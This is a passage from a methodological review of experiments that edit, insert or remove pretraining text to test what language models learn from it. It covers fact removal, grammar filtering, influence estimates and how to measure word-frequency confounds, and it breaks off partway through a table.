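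The edits also trained the models against a pattern they had already learned. The Pythia models had trained on unedited pronouns for at least 79% of their run, and usually 93%, before Biderman and colleagues intervened. These experiments are therefore strong evidence that a behaviour responds to a pattern in the text, but weaker evidence of how much the original text contributed to it.

Finally, the tests closely matched the edits. WinoBias tests how models pair pronouns with professions, and the researchers had changed those pairings in the training text. A prompt with 64 worked examples is a long series of parallel phrases. If the pronoun researchers had instead asked their models to write job references, they might have found a smaller effect, because many other features of the training text would influence the result.

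### Changing a single passage

The smallest natural intervention is to add one passage and train on it once. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured its effect on a complete training run. They trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch, in eight groups of four, each model on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. The four models in each group shared a random seed, which fixed their starting parameters and data order, and they were bit-for-bit identical for the first 199 steps.

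At the next recorded step, 200 of 9,536, the researchers replaced one of the 256 sequences in the batch for three of the four models in each group. Each replacement contained a 194-token passage, about one in every 13 million tokens the model would train on. One passage was a true account of Jimmie Nicol, who briefly stood in as the Beatles' drummer and whose full name appears four times in the training text. Another was about an invented pianist, Gizmo Harrington, and the third was a string of random characters. The fourth model trained on the original sequence, which gave 24 pairs of runs with and without an inserted passage.

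The three inserted sequences differed only in the 194-token passage, so Speck and Shepard isolated what a model had learned from a passage by comparing models trained on different ones. Fifty steps after the insertion, models trained on the Harrington passage predicted it better than models trained on the Nicol passage did, by 0.039 nats per token. (A nat is a unit of loss, and this difference means giving each correct token about 4% more probability.) On the Nicol passage, the models trained on it had an advantage of 0.044 nats per token. Both effects appeared in all eight groups, so a single exposure taught the models something measurable.

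Neither effect was detectable by the end of training. This is good evidence of forgetting for the Harrington passage, since the experiment would probably have detected any remaining effect above 0.025 nats. The evidence is weaker for the Nicol passage. Its final measurements varied more, so the experiment could reliably detect only effects above 0.079 nats, which is larger than the original effect.

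A difference in the models' parameters did persist. At the end of training, the distance between a model with an inserted passage and its unchanged counterpart was 44% of the distance between two models with different random seeds. Most of this gap had opened by the middle of training, long after the insertion. But the gap was almost the same size for the true story, the invented one and the random characters, so it resulted from changing the data at all rather than from the passage's content. Small differences between two training runs tend to grow because each step builds on the last.

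This drift had little effect on behaviour by the researchers' main measure. They mixed the parameters of two finished models in various proportions and checked how much worse the mixtures predicted new text. Mixing models with different seeds raised the loss by up to 4.93 nats on average, compared with 0.15 nats for a model with an inserted passage and its counterpart. A large difference in parameters after a small edit is therefore not evidence that the edited text still influences what the models do.

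Drift can also be mistaken for learning. The largest difference Speck and Shepard found on any passage at the end of training was between models with an insertion and their unchanged counterparts, and neither had trained on that passage. A researcher who compared only models with and without an insertion could have taken such a difference for memorization of the text.

### When to expect an effect from a small edit

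A small edit is most likely to show an effect if it covers most instances of the relevant pattern in the text the model has yet to train on. Researchers can count these instances in advance. Suppose 2,000 documents in a stretch of text link Paris with France. Hiding "France" in 1,900 of them is a strong intervention even if it changes a tiny share of the tokens, whereas hiding it in 100 leaves nearly all the evidence in place.

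Very few examples can matter if the pattern is rare. *Nothing from Something* (2026) trained a GPT-2-sized model, which had already trained on web text, on a set of sums and varied the number of problems containing zero. With 64 such problems, or 0.64% of the set, the model answered more than 60% of test problems correctly. With 1,024, its accuracy exceeded 90%. The experiment added examples to a small specialised dataset, whereas a common pattern in pretraining text would have many more sources.

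The choice of operation also matters. Loss masking was enough to suppress copying in a model that had never learned to copy. When a model already has the behaviour, a small edit is more likely to show an effect if it adds contrary evidence, but the result then partly measures unlearning.

The test should measure the edited pattern as directly as possible, because even closely related skills can respond differently to the same training. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied how models use definitions in a prompt. In their main test, the prompt defines endings for made-up words, shows three of the four possible combinations and asks for the fourth. Models got better at this after continued training on synthetic documents that defined endings and then asked about them. Natural text that defined a term and later used it did not help with the made-up words,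 even after a billion tokens. Exercises built from real documents left performance on made-up words unchanged, but helped models follow prompts that gave familiar labels new meanings. An experimenter using only the made-up-word test would have missed that benefit.

Biderman, Nadkarni, Chen and their colleagues all tested their models at the end of training on the edited text, so their results do not show whether the effects would survive a long period of further training on ordinary text. The single-passage experiment gives reason to doubt that very small effects would. To learn whether a piece of text had an influence, a researcher should test the model soon after it trains on that text, and test it again at the end of training to support any claim about the finished model.

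If an effect is still too small to detect, Speck and Shepard suggest larger, repeated or earlier insertions, or a test aimed at the inserted content. They also recommend using more passages. In their experiment, adding another pair of passages would have taken about as many resources as adding another random seed, and only more passages could show whether the result holds for other texts.

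## What removing documents does, and how much has to go

Although removing whole documents should work where a small edit fails, models have often kept much of what researchers tried to remove, because other documents supplied the same information or enough clues to guess it.

### Facts that link two names

Nadkarni and colleagues tested facts from 12 relations in the ParaRel dataset, including citizenship, location and ownership. Each fact links a subject to an object, such as Greece to its capital, Athens. For that fact, they prompted the model with "The capital city of Greece is" and checked whether it ranked Athens above the other candidates. They also calculated a majority baseline, the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer for each relation.

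They tried two strengths of removal on four short stretches of training. The milder one replaced every document that contained both names in a target fact, and the stronger one replaced every document that contained either name. The table gives the share of documents each replaced, with the share of tokens in brackets.

| Model and training steps | Target facts | Both names | Either name |
|---|---|---|---|
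| 1B, 1,500–2,000 | 116–121 | 2.9% (6.1%) | 24.0% (37.3%) |
| 1B, 2,500–3,000 | 362–367 | 4.7% (8.5%) | 35.0% (50.4%) |
| 7B, 2,000–2,150 | 272 | 2.2% (4.7%) | 43.7% (53.4%) |
| 7B, 3,000–3,150 | 62 | 0.5% (1.0%) | 17.3% (28.2%) |

The milder removal lowered accuracy in all four cases but left it 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the majority baseline. The stronger removal suppressed learning completely in all four. Accuracy on the other ParaRel facts barely changed.

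Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that cooccurrence in the most recent text helps a model learn a fact but does not account for all the learning. The stronger removal is harder to interpret because many ParaRel answers are countries or languages that appear in a lot of unrelated text. It changed 7 to 35 times as many documents as the milder removal, and the researchers tested nothing in between. The experiment therefore shows that the documents mentioning either name were necessary as a group, but not which of them mattered or how few would have been enough.

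Some of the accuracy that remained after the milder removal may not reflect knowledge of the pair. ParaRel includes the facts that the Ferrari 365 is a product of Ferrari and that Mezhdurechensky District is in Russia. A model could guess both answers from the subjects' names, and the majority baseline does not account for such guesses.

The researchers also tried to make the model learn facts one checkpoint early by adding documents that contained both names. The added documents replaced 1.3% to 9.9% of the documents in the stretch. Accuracy rose well above the majority baseline in every case but did not reach 100%. The original model had answered all of these questions correctly at the next checkpoint, so other text probably contributed to its learning too.

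### Questions without an obvious pair of names

To study the many questions that do not link two names, Nadkarni and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from OpenBookQA and SciQ, which test science, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. A typical MMLU question asks what herpetologists study.

They searched for relevant documents with two methods, BM25 and Dense Passage Retriever (DPR). BM25 scores a document by the words it shares with the query, giving more weight to rarer words. DPR uses trained models to turn the query and the document into lists of numbers, then compares the lists. Each query contained a question and its correct answer. For each question, they replaced the 1,000 highest-scoring documents in the stretch. Exploratory runs with 2,000 gave similar results.

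| Model and test | Accuracy, original text | After BM25 removal | After DPR removal | Tokens replaced (BM25, DPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 17.9%, 10.9% |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 5.1%, 3.2% |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% | 18.9%, 10.3% |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% | 16.0%, 9.7% |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% | 8.4%, 5.1% |
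| 7B, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 26.0%, 14.3% |

Every removal lowered average accuracy, but none brought it close to the majority baselines of 25% to 28%. BM25 had a larger effect than DPR throughout. This may be because it found more relevant documents, but it also replaced 1.6 to 1.8 times as many tokens, so the experiment does not separate the effect of relevance from the effect of replacing more tokens.

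The share of tokens replaced, taken alone, poorly predicts how much accuracy falls. On MMLU, BM25 removal replaced a slightly smaller share of tokens for the larger model than for the smaller one, yet accuracy fell by 38.0 points in the larger model and 13.8 in the smaller. On OpenBookQA, replacing just 5.1% of tokens lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 18.5 points, though that result is based on only 47 questions.

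The effect of adding documents varied widely. With documents chosen by BM25, the larger model's accuracy rose from 11.9% to 59.4% on SciQ and from 13.6% to 53.7% on MMLU. The smaller model improved much less on MMLU, from 21.3% to 29.1%, and adding documents chosen by DPR slightly lowered its OpenBookQA score. The small gains are weak evidence of learning because the researchers had chosen questions that the model was still getting wrong, so any change that scrambled its answers would tend to raise accuracy towards the 25% expected from guessing. Scrambled answers would not explain a score as high as 59.4%.

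### Errors in matching

A removal can fail because the matching rule picked the wrong documents. Nadkarni and colleagues checked this by asking GPT-5 to judge up to 20 matched documents for each target item in the experiments on the smaller model. Depending on the test and the matching method, 9.8% to 61.3% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and 39.8% to 91.8% were at least on a related topic. One of the researchers judged a smaller sample by hand and agreed with GPT-5 moderately well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

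Some of the errors occurred because documents shared words with the question. For a question about what increases when someone squeezes a party balloon, BM25 retrieved a description of a homemade musical instrument that included a balloon. For the multiple-choice questions, GPT-5 judged only the 20 highest-scoring of the 1,000 documents the researchers replaced, so the rest were probably even less relevant.

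These percentages measure precision, the share of replaced documents that were relevant. Low precision adds confounds, and it explains why a large dose can have a small effect, since much of the replaced text had nothing to do with the question. The GPT-5 check did not measure recall, the share of all relevant documents that the rule finds, so it can't be used to estimate how many relevant documents were left in the training text.

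Even a classifier trained to find documents on a subject can miss many of them. *DETER* (2026), which studies ways to suppress a subject during pretraining, used one to find medical documents. At the threshold that best balanced precision and recall, 15% of the medical documents would have stayed in the corpus. The researchers instead removed the highest-scoring documents until they had removed 20% of all tokens, accepting that they would wrongly remove more text so that they would miss fewer medical documents. They cite earlier evidence that models get much better at predicting text on a filtered subject when even a few documents about it remain.

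An experiment with the programming language Rust helps explain why a few documents can matter so much. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) compared two seven-billion-parameter models, one of them trained on text with Rust filtered out. After 15,000 steps, the filtered model predicted terms in Rust documents with 51.7% accuracy, compared with 76.4% for the unfiltered model. When the filtered model tried to write Rust, 17.6% of its attempts still compiled, compared with 44.7% for the unfiltered model.

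The researchers then continued training the filtered model on the full mixture of text, including Rust. It closed half of the gap in term accuracy after 9.4 million tokens. The unfiltered model had needed 450 million tokens from the start of its training to reach the same accuracy, about 48 times as many. A model that has learned other things well can evidently learn a missing subject quickly. If a filter misses 15% of the relevant documents, the model may therefore retain far more than 15% of the ability. However, the experiment reintroduced Rust late in training, so it does not measure the effect of documents that the filter misses from the beginning.

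### Other sources of the same fact

Even perfect matching would leave redundancy, where several parts of the training text support the same answer. In the ParaRel experiments, the model could still draw on earlier documents or on chains of documents linking the two names. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that it might also learn from text about other names that it represents similarly.

Earlier documents cannot be the whole explanation, because models still learn some facts when researchers filter the entire corpus. Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences supporting the facts they studied and trained models from scratch. They considered only facts whose two names appeared together at least 10 times, and counted a fact as learned only if the model chose the right answer under three different wordings. Removing the sentences lowered accuracy from 18.8% to 15.1% for models trained on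 a general corpus, and from 20.5% to 17.3% for models trained on Wikipedia.

These small falls in overall accuracy understate how many individual answers changed, because gains offset many of the losses. The unfiltered Wikipedia model knew about 660 of the 3,221 facts tested, and the filtered model failed on 261 of those. Since the net fall was only about 100 facts, the filtered model must have gained roughly 160 others. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of wrong answers that had competed with the right ones. For example, a model that had confused Prague with Warsaw might correctly choose Prague for the Czech Republic once "Warsaw" was removed. Some of the gains and losses could also be chance, because the researchers trained each model only once and used a different data order for the filtered version.

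Evidence left in the training text can lead to the wrong conclusion about where a model learned a fact. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested whether a model could use facts it had learned in English to answer questions in Persian, which required keeping those facts out of the Persian training text. When the researchers removed only sentences containing both the subject and the object, the model still answered many of the Persian questions correctly. It answered some correctly in Persian but not in English. The score for such cases reached 30.1% on the harder version of the test, and this knowledge is very unlikely to have come from English.

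The researchers therefore used a stricter removal as their main test, taking out every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject. Removing a similar amount of other text left accuracy almost unchanged. If they had relied on cooccurrence alone, they could have mistaken answers the model had learned in Persian for transfer from English.

Sometimes a model can work out a fact even after its only explicit source has gone. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) measures this with a truth ratio:

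truth ratio = likelihood of the correct answer / likelihood of plausible wrong answers

The researchers took facts that appeared in a single article and retrained the model without that article. They call a fact unique if its truth ratio then falls below 1, and inferred if it stays above 1. A model can get an inferred fact right from general knowledge or from the next most similar article. Removing an article therefore shows what the model can learn only from that article, which may be much less than what the article states.

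Very broad interventions can overcome most of this redundancy, but they introduce more confounds. The ParaRel experiments overcame most of it by replacing documents that contained either name, and Cohen and colleagues did so by replacing names with placeholders throughout a corpus.

### Grammar without direct examples

Researchers can test removal more systematically with grammatical constructions, because software can often recognise them from the structure of a sentence. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) describes Filtered Corpus Training, a method Jumelet developed with Abhinav Patil and others. They wrote 15 filters for a Wikipedia corpus of 83 million tokens. Each was designed to remove every sentence containing a particular construction, even if it also removed some sentences without it. They then cut all the corpora to the same number of sentences and trained models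 from scratch, with five random seeds for each corpus.

One filter removed sentences whose subject contains a noun with a prepositional phrase attached, such as "a sketch of lights". The researchers then tested whether the model gave "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" a higher probability than the same sentence with "don't". To get this right, the model had to combine what it had learned about verbs in simpler sentences and about prepositional phrases elsewhere, such as in objects.

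On the tests matching each filter, accuracy fell by an average of 4.6 points for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and 5.4 points for LSTMs, an older type. The transformers trained on filtered data still averaged 68.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models had evidently learned much of the grammar from indirect evidence, meaning sentences with related constructions but not the one tested.

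The amount of text removed was again a poor guide to the effect. The filter for prepositional phrases removed 18.5% of sentences and lowered the transformers' scores by 7.9 points. Another filter removed just 0.09% of the corpus, the sentences in which words such as "ever" depend on "only", as in "Only Bill would ever complain", but it lowered the transformers' scores by 29.3 points. The LSTMs lost more from the first filter (23.2 points) than from the second (6.9 points). How much a model can recover from indirect evidence therefore depends on the type of network as well as the text.

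Accuracy also missed part of the effect. Jumelet measured how strongly each model preferred the grammatical sentence:

margin = log p(grammatical sentence) − log p(ungrammatical sentence)

The model is correct whenever the margin is above zero. Filtering generally moved the margins closer to zero, including on tests where accuracy hardly changed.

#### Newer filtering experiments

In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) used similar filtering to study constructions that children learn despite rarely or never hearing examples that settle the rule. They removed all direct examples from corpora of 10 to 50 million words, mostly transcribed speech. For comparison, they put direct examples back at their natural rate, about 0.2% of sentences for one construction and 0.07% for another.

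The transformers scored above chance on all four groups of constructions even when trained on 10 million words with no direct examples. Including the examples had no consistent benefit. With 50 million words, average accuracy was 69.0% without them and 66.9% with them. However, with 10 million words, the transformers trained without the examples scored only 55.7% on forming questions and 52.8% on words such as "herself", so removing the examples could hardly have lowered those scores.

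Sindlinger and colleagues got much larger effects from filtering grammar than from filtering facts. They studied four constructions in corpora of up to 5.6 billion tokens. In corpora of at least 1.3 billion tokens, removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy to about chance or below for three of the four. For words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation or something similar, accuracy at the largest size fell from 86% to 54%. The result for word order in questions is less clear, because the unfiltered model scored only 39.3% at 1.3 billion tokens, already below chance.

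Sindlinger and colleagues' results may differ from those in Filtered Corpus Training because the two studies left different amounts of related evidence in place. Jumelet and his colleagues removed words such as "ever" from one type of sentence at a time, so the model could still learn from their use in the others. Sindlinger and colleagues targeted such words in every permitted context. The studies also used different test sentences and corpora of different sizes, so the breadth of the removal may not be the only reason. But both sets of results fit the view that the share of the useful evidence removed matters more than the share of the corpus removed.

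### Documents that state a fact and documents that influence it

Removing the documents that state a fact is the obvious way to remove the fact, but it may miss the documents that most affect the model's answer. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared these two groups of documents using an eight-billion-parameter model trained on a 160-billion-token web corpus.

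Their method, TrackStar, estimates how much training on a passage would help the model give a particular answer. It calculates the gradient of the loss on the passage and on the question with its answer, compresses and corrects both, and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

influence = G(passage) · G(question and answer) / (|G(passage)| × |G(question and answer)|)

Here G is the corrected gradient, and the vertical bars denote its length. A score near 1 means that a training step on the passage would change the parameters in almost the same way as a step on the answer.

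To check these estimates, the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. For each search method, they averaged this change over 10 passages per question. The table shows the results for 5,415 facts from a search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences.

| Source of the passages | Rise in probability of the answer |
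|---|---|
| TrackStar | 0.90 points |
| Sentences labelled as stating the fact | 0.52 points |
| BM25 | 0.41 points |

BM25 was much better at finding sentences that stated the fact. Its top 10 results included at least one such sentence for 77% of the facts, compared with 50% for TrackStar. Yet when the researchers searched the whole training corpus, the passages TrackStar found raised the probability by 2.11 points, compared with 0.83 for those BM25 found.

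Two features of the test probably exaggerate the difference. The test consists of a single gradient step, which favors TrackStar because it selects passages by their gradients. The researchers also started from the finished model. If it already predicted a fact well, training on another statement of the fact would have improved the prediction little, even if the model had originally learned the fact from similar statements.

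Still, the passages suggest how a model can reach an answer without a passage that states the fact. Asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa. The most influential passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have linked the name to Ethiopia and guessed the capital. When the model was asked for a writer's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. 62% of the influential passages contained at least part of the answer's name, so many may have made that answer more likely in general.

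Sindlinger and colleagues found the same tendency in their Wikipedia model, using a different estimate of influence. On average, 66% of the 10 most influential sentences for each fact mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers think their method gave too much weight to very short sentences, so the exact shares are uncertain. For grammar, Dai and colleagues found by retraining that removing influential indirect sentences did more damage than removing the same number of direct examples.

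These findings could explain the ParaRel results. Replacing documents that contain both names removes most explicit statements of a fact, but leaves the far more numerous documents that mention one name and make the answer a good guess. Replacing documents that contain either name removes those too. A researcher could test this explanation by replacing documents that contain both names, then also replacing, in stages, those that mention only the rarer name. If accuracy fell sharply before the researcher replaced any documents that mention only the more common name, it would be possible to suppress the fact without replacing half the text.

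The amount of data that has to be removed may also depend on model size. Chang and colleagues found that as models grew from 154 million to eight billion parameters, and as training went on, the most influential passages were increasingly those that stated the fact. If more capable models rely more on explicit statements, removing those statements should affect them more than the small models used in most of these experiments.

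## Checking whether word frequencies moved

Removing documents that mention Athens also makes the word "Athens" rarer in the training data. If the model then fails to name Athens as the capital of Greece, it may not have learned the fact, or it may just be less likely to produce a rarer word. A frequency confound is a change in the token distribution that could explain an effect the researcher attributes to something else. Small edits can introduce one too, since changing "he" to "she" makes one word rarer and the other more common.

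### How frequency alone can change an answer

Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, separated the effect of word frequency from the learning of subject-verb agreement. They trained from scratch, on 2.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, a BERT model, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. If the verb is missing from "The section ... nothing", the model should prefer "adds" to "add". Many of the test sentences were grammatical but meaningless, so only the subject showed which form of the verb was right.

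On these sentences, the model made errors 2.2% of the time when the right form was at least 16 times as common in the training text as the wrong one, and 62.5% of the time when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common as the right one. These figures alone do not show what causes the errors, because a form that is common relative to its alternative also tends to be common in absolute terms.

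To separate the effects of a verb form's absolute and relative frequency, Wei and colleagues chose 60 verbs, removed every sentence containing them from the training data, and put back a set number. In one experiment, each verb's singular and plural forms appeared equally often, from once to 10,000 times. Errors fell steadily as the count rose. In another, the researchers held one form at 100 or 1,000 appearances and varied the other from 1 to 10,000. Errors on the fixed form rose as the other form became more common.

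The restored sentences made up less than 1% of the training text and hardly affected the model's general ability. The model filled in 59.91% of hidden words correctly with one example of each form, and 59.96% with 10,000.

The researchers also trained small classifiers to predict whether a verb was singular or plural from BERT's internal representation of it. The classifiers did worse on rare verbs, so the model had probably not learned which of their forms were plural. But making the competing form more common did not affect the classifiers' accuracy, so the model still represented whether the verb was singular or plural, even though it produced the more common form.

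A wrong answer after an intervention therefore does not prove that the model has lost the knowledge. If an edit makes "Paris" much rarer than "Madrid" in the training data, the model could still represent the link between Paris and France but give "Madrid" a higher probability.

### Evidence from newer models

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies how often pairs of names appear in pretraining data. For some relations, such as the one between musicians and their instruments, a single linear transformation (a matrix multiplication plus a fixed offset) closely approximates how the model maps one name to the other. Researchers can test the transformation by using it to edit the model's representation of Miles Davis, then checking whether the model says he plays the guitar instead of the trumpet.

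Across 25 relations, these edits worked better when the paired names cooccurred more often. Average success passed 90% at about 1,100 cooccurrences per pair for GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. The threshold was about 2,000 for an OLMo model with seven billion parameters and about 4,400 for one with a billion. It made little difference whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training.

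Merullo and colleagues did not change any text, so their results are correlations, and common pairs may differ from rare ones in other ways. But if frequency is the cause, an edit that cuts a relation's average cooccurrence count from 3,000 to 1,000 could change how a model represents that relation, even if the edit had a different purpose. Counting single words would not reveal the drop, because the names could remain just as common while appearing together less often.

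Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, tested how far the frequencies of single words can predict accuracy. They compared the words in a test with the words in a training corpus using unigram cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −sum over words of (share of the word in the test) × log₂(share of the word in the corpus)

A low cross-entropy means the test's words are common in the corpus. Kim and colleagues trained models of up to 3.36 billion parameters on four corpora. On all ten tests, models did better when trained on a corpus with lower cross-entropy. Nearly all the tests' vocabulary appeared in every corpus, so the corpora differed mainly in how often they used those words.

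They also differed in quality and genre. To reduce this problem, the researchers compared selections from a single web corpus, DCLM. They ranked its documents by how much each one raised or lowered the cross-entropy for a group of seven tests, kept the best 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, and trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens from each selection. Average accuracy on the seven tests rose steadily as the filter tightened, by about 14 percentage points per bit of cross-entropy removed. Accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend. In a second corpus, the gain on the seven tests was about 8 points per bit.

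This still doesn't isolate the effect of frequency, because choosing documents by their words also selects for subject and style. Kim and colleagues compared their filter with one that chose documents by similarity of meaning. The second filter matched the tests' word frequencies less closely, but in one of four comparisons the models trained on its selection did at least as well, so something other than the frequency of single words must have helped them.

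Cross-entropy also failed to predict which corpus would give the best results on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English. Word frequencies can still affect grammar, since errors in the BERT experiments depended on the frequencies of two particular verb forms. A measure of the whole vocabulary can easily miss a change that small, so a researcher should check both the overall distribution and the words that matter to the test.

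### Measuring the shift

Two common measures compare the distribution of words before and after an edit. Write p(w) for a word's share of the original text and q(w) for its share of the changed text. Total variation adds up the differences and halves the result:

total variation = ½ × sum over words of |p(w) − q(w)|

We halve the sum because any share one word loses, other words gain, so each shift is counted twice. The result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for texts with no words in common. A value of 0.08 means 8% of the text's total frequency has moved from some words to others. For comparison, Kim and colleagues found a total variation of 0.40 between the words in their group of seven tests and those in the other four.

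Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, m(w) = (p(w) + q(w)) / 2:

divergence = ½ × sum of p(w) × log₂(p(w)/m(w)) + ½ × sum of q(w) × log₂(q(w)/m(w))

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and this measure also runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a text of 100 tokens uses only three words, and a researcher changes every "he" to "she".

| Word | Original share, p | Changed share, q | Average, m |
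|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| he | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| she | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Total variation is ½ × (0 + 0.08 + 0.08) = 0.08, the same as the share of tokens changed. For the divergence, "the" contributes nothing because its share is constant, and a word with a share of zero contributes nothing to that half of the formula:

- original against average: 0.08 × log₂(0.08/0.04) + 0.02 × log₂(0.02/0.06) = 0.0483
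- changed against average: 0.10 × log₂(0.10/0.06) = 0.0737
- divergence: ½ × (0.0483 + 0.0737) = 0.061 bits

Divergence is more sensitive than total variation to changes in the frequency of rare words, and so to an edit that nearly eliminates a word. If the same eight tokens had moved between two common words, taking one from 50% to 42% and the other from 40% to 48%, total variation would still be 0.08. The divergence would be only 0.005 bits, because neither word's frequency would have changed much in proportion.

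### The shifts in published experiments

Nadkarni and colleagues calculated Jensen–Shannon divergence for all their interventions, comparing the tokens in each stretch of training text before and after the change.

| Intervention | Tokens changed | Reported divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping pronouns | 0.4–0.7% | 0.006–0.021 |
| Replacing documents that contain both names of a fact | 1.0–8.5% | 0.003–0.017 |
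| Adding documents that contain both names | 2.5–18.3% | 0.005–0.031 |
| Replacing documents found by BM25 or DPR | 3.2–26.0% | 0.008–0.041 |
| Replacing documents that contain either name | 28.2–53.4% | 0.047–0.096 |

The pronoun swaps moved the token distribution about as much as replacing documents that contained both names, but changed far fewer tokens. The highest score for a pronoun swap was 0.021, slightly above the 0.020 for replacing the documents that BM25 found for MMLU questions in the smaller model. That replacement changed 17.9% of tokens, about 30 times as many as the swap.

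A small token edit can introduce as large a frequency confound as a much bigger document replacement. When one document replaces another, much of the change in word frequency cancels out because both contain many common words such as "the" and "of". In each pronoun swap, by contrast, every edit moved frequency in the same direction, from one small group of words to another.

#### A problem with the figures

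The reported values for the pronoun swaps cannot be divergences as defined above. Changing one token in a text of N tokens moves at most 1/N of the frequency from one word to another, so total variation cannot exceed the share of tokens changed. Divergence in bits cannot exceed total variation, so it has the same limit. In the three-word example, the divergence is 0.061 and the share of tokens changed is 0.08. For all four pronoun swaps, the reported value exceeds the share of tokens changed by more than rounding could explain.

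| Pronoun swap | Share of tokens changed | Reported divergence | Reported value squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, majority-male professions | 0.006 | 0.021 | 0.00044 |
| 1B, majority-female professions | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.00010 |
| 7B, majority-male professions | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.00020 |
| 7B, majority-female professions | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.00004 |

The researchers probably reported the square root of the divergence, known as the Jensen–Shannon distance. In the three-word example, the square root is 0.247, well above the share of tokens changed. The mistake would be easy to make, because the "jensenshannon" function in SciPy, a widely used Python library for scientific computing, returns the square root. Squaring the reported values brings all four below the limit.

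This explanation is an inference from the numbers. The researchers may instead have compared only the matched documents, where pronouns make up a larger share of the text, although they describe the comparison as covering the whole stretch. Using natural logarithms would not solve the problem, since it makes the divergence smaller and the limit tighter.

If the values are square roots, the interventions keep the same order, because squaring positive numbers preserves their order, so the conclusion about small edits stands. Squaring does increase the ratio between the largest document replacement and the largest pronoun swap, from between four and five as reported (0.096 against 0.021) to about 21.

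#### What the overall score can miss

An overall score is a poor guide to how much behaviour will change. Replacing the documents that BM25 found for MMLU questions produced a score of 0.020 in both model sizes, but accuracy fell nearly three times as far in the larger model. The runs also differed in other ways, including the questions and the stage of training, so this result does not rule out an effect of frequency, but researchers cannot infer the size of the confound from the score alone.

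The score can also be low when the words that matter have changed completely. If an edit removes a name that makes up one in every 100,000 tokens, the divergence rises by only about 0.000005 bits, even though the model no longer trains on that name. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document that contained either name in a fact, which removed both names from the matched part of the text. The model could have failed to learn the facts partly because the names were missing, and a single score for the whole vocabulary cannot separate this effect from the loss of information about how the names relate.

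The researcher should therefore count each possible answer before and after the edit, along with the other main words in the test. For the France question, this means counting competitors such as "Madrid" and "Lyon" as well as "Paris", since the BERT experiments show that both absolute and relative frequency matter. The researcher can also calculate the divergence between two neighbouring stretches of unedited text to see how much word frequencies vary in ordinary training.

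Whether a shift in word frequencies matters also depends on the test. The answers in the Pythia test were pronouns, so a general preference for one pronoun could have produced much of the effect. It could not have done so in the OLMo 2 test, where the answers were professions.

### Edits that preserve frequency

Preventing a frequency shift is better than estimating its effect afterwards. Several kinds of edit can change the relationship between words while keeping each word's total count the same or nearly the same.

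#### Swapping in both directions

Both pronoun experiments swapped pronouns in one direction at a time. In the three-word example, swapping in both directions would change all ten pronouns instead of eight, leaving two "he" and eight "she". This would edit more tokens but lower total variation from 0.08 to 0.06 and the divergence from 0.061 to 0.028 bits.

The remaining shift comes from the imbalance in the original text, which the swap reverses. Swapping each document with a probability of one half, as Hall Maudslay and colleagues do, would reduce the shift further. On average, this would leave five of each pronoun, with a total variation of 0.03 and a divergence of 0.007 bits. To preserve the totals exactly, the researcher has to make equal numbers of changes in each direction.

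The OLMo 2 experiments could have come close to this without extra edits. The smaller model's two interventions covered the same 500 steps and changed almost equal shares of tokens in opposite directions. Making both sets of changes in one run would have left a net shift of about 0.1% of tokens, and the researchers could still have scored the two groups of professions separately.

A combined run would need a rule for documents that mention both kinds of profession. The totals for individual words might also change, because "her" corresponds to both "his" and "him". The researcher would have to count each form separately.

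#### Compensating in unrelated documents

If the hypothesis calls for changes in only one direction, the researcher can make the opposite changes in other documents. For example, for every "he" they change to "she" in a document about a majority-male profession, they can change a "she" to "he" in a document that mentions none of the target professions. This changes how often each pronoun appears with those professions while keeping the total number of each pronoun the same.

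Compensating edits double the number of edited tokens and give the unrelated documents new associations. Spreading these edits at random over many documents makes them less likely to create a new pattern, such as an excess of men in texts about nursing homes. The method also requires enough unrelated text containing the right words. It could not have worked in the Pythia experiment, which changed masculine pronouns everywhere and left no unrelated documents to compensate in.

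#### Separating two names without making either rarer

Breaking a cooccurrence usually makes at least one of the words rarer, but it doesn't have to. Suppose 100 documents in a stretch of text mention both Paris and France, 50 mention only Paris, and 400 mention only France. Each name appears once in each document that mentions it.

| Edit | "Paris" | "France" | Documents with both |
|---|---|---|---|
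| None | 150 | 500 | 100 |
| Hide "France" in the shared documents | 150 | 400 | 0 |
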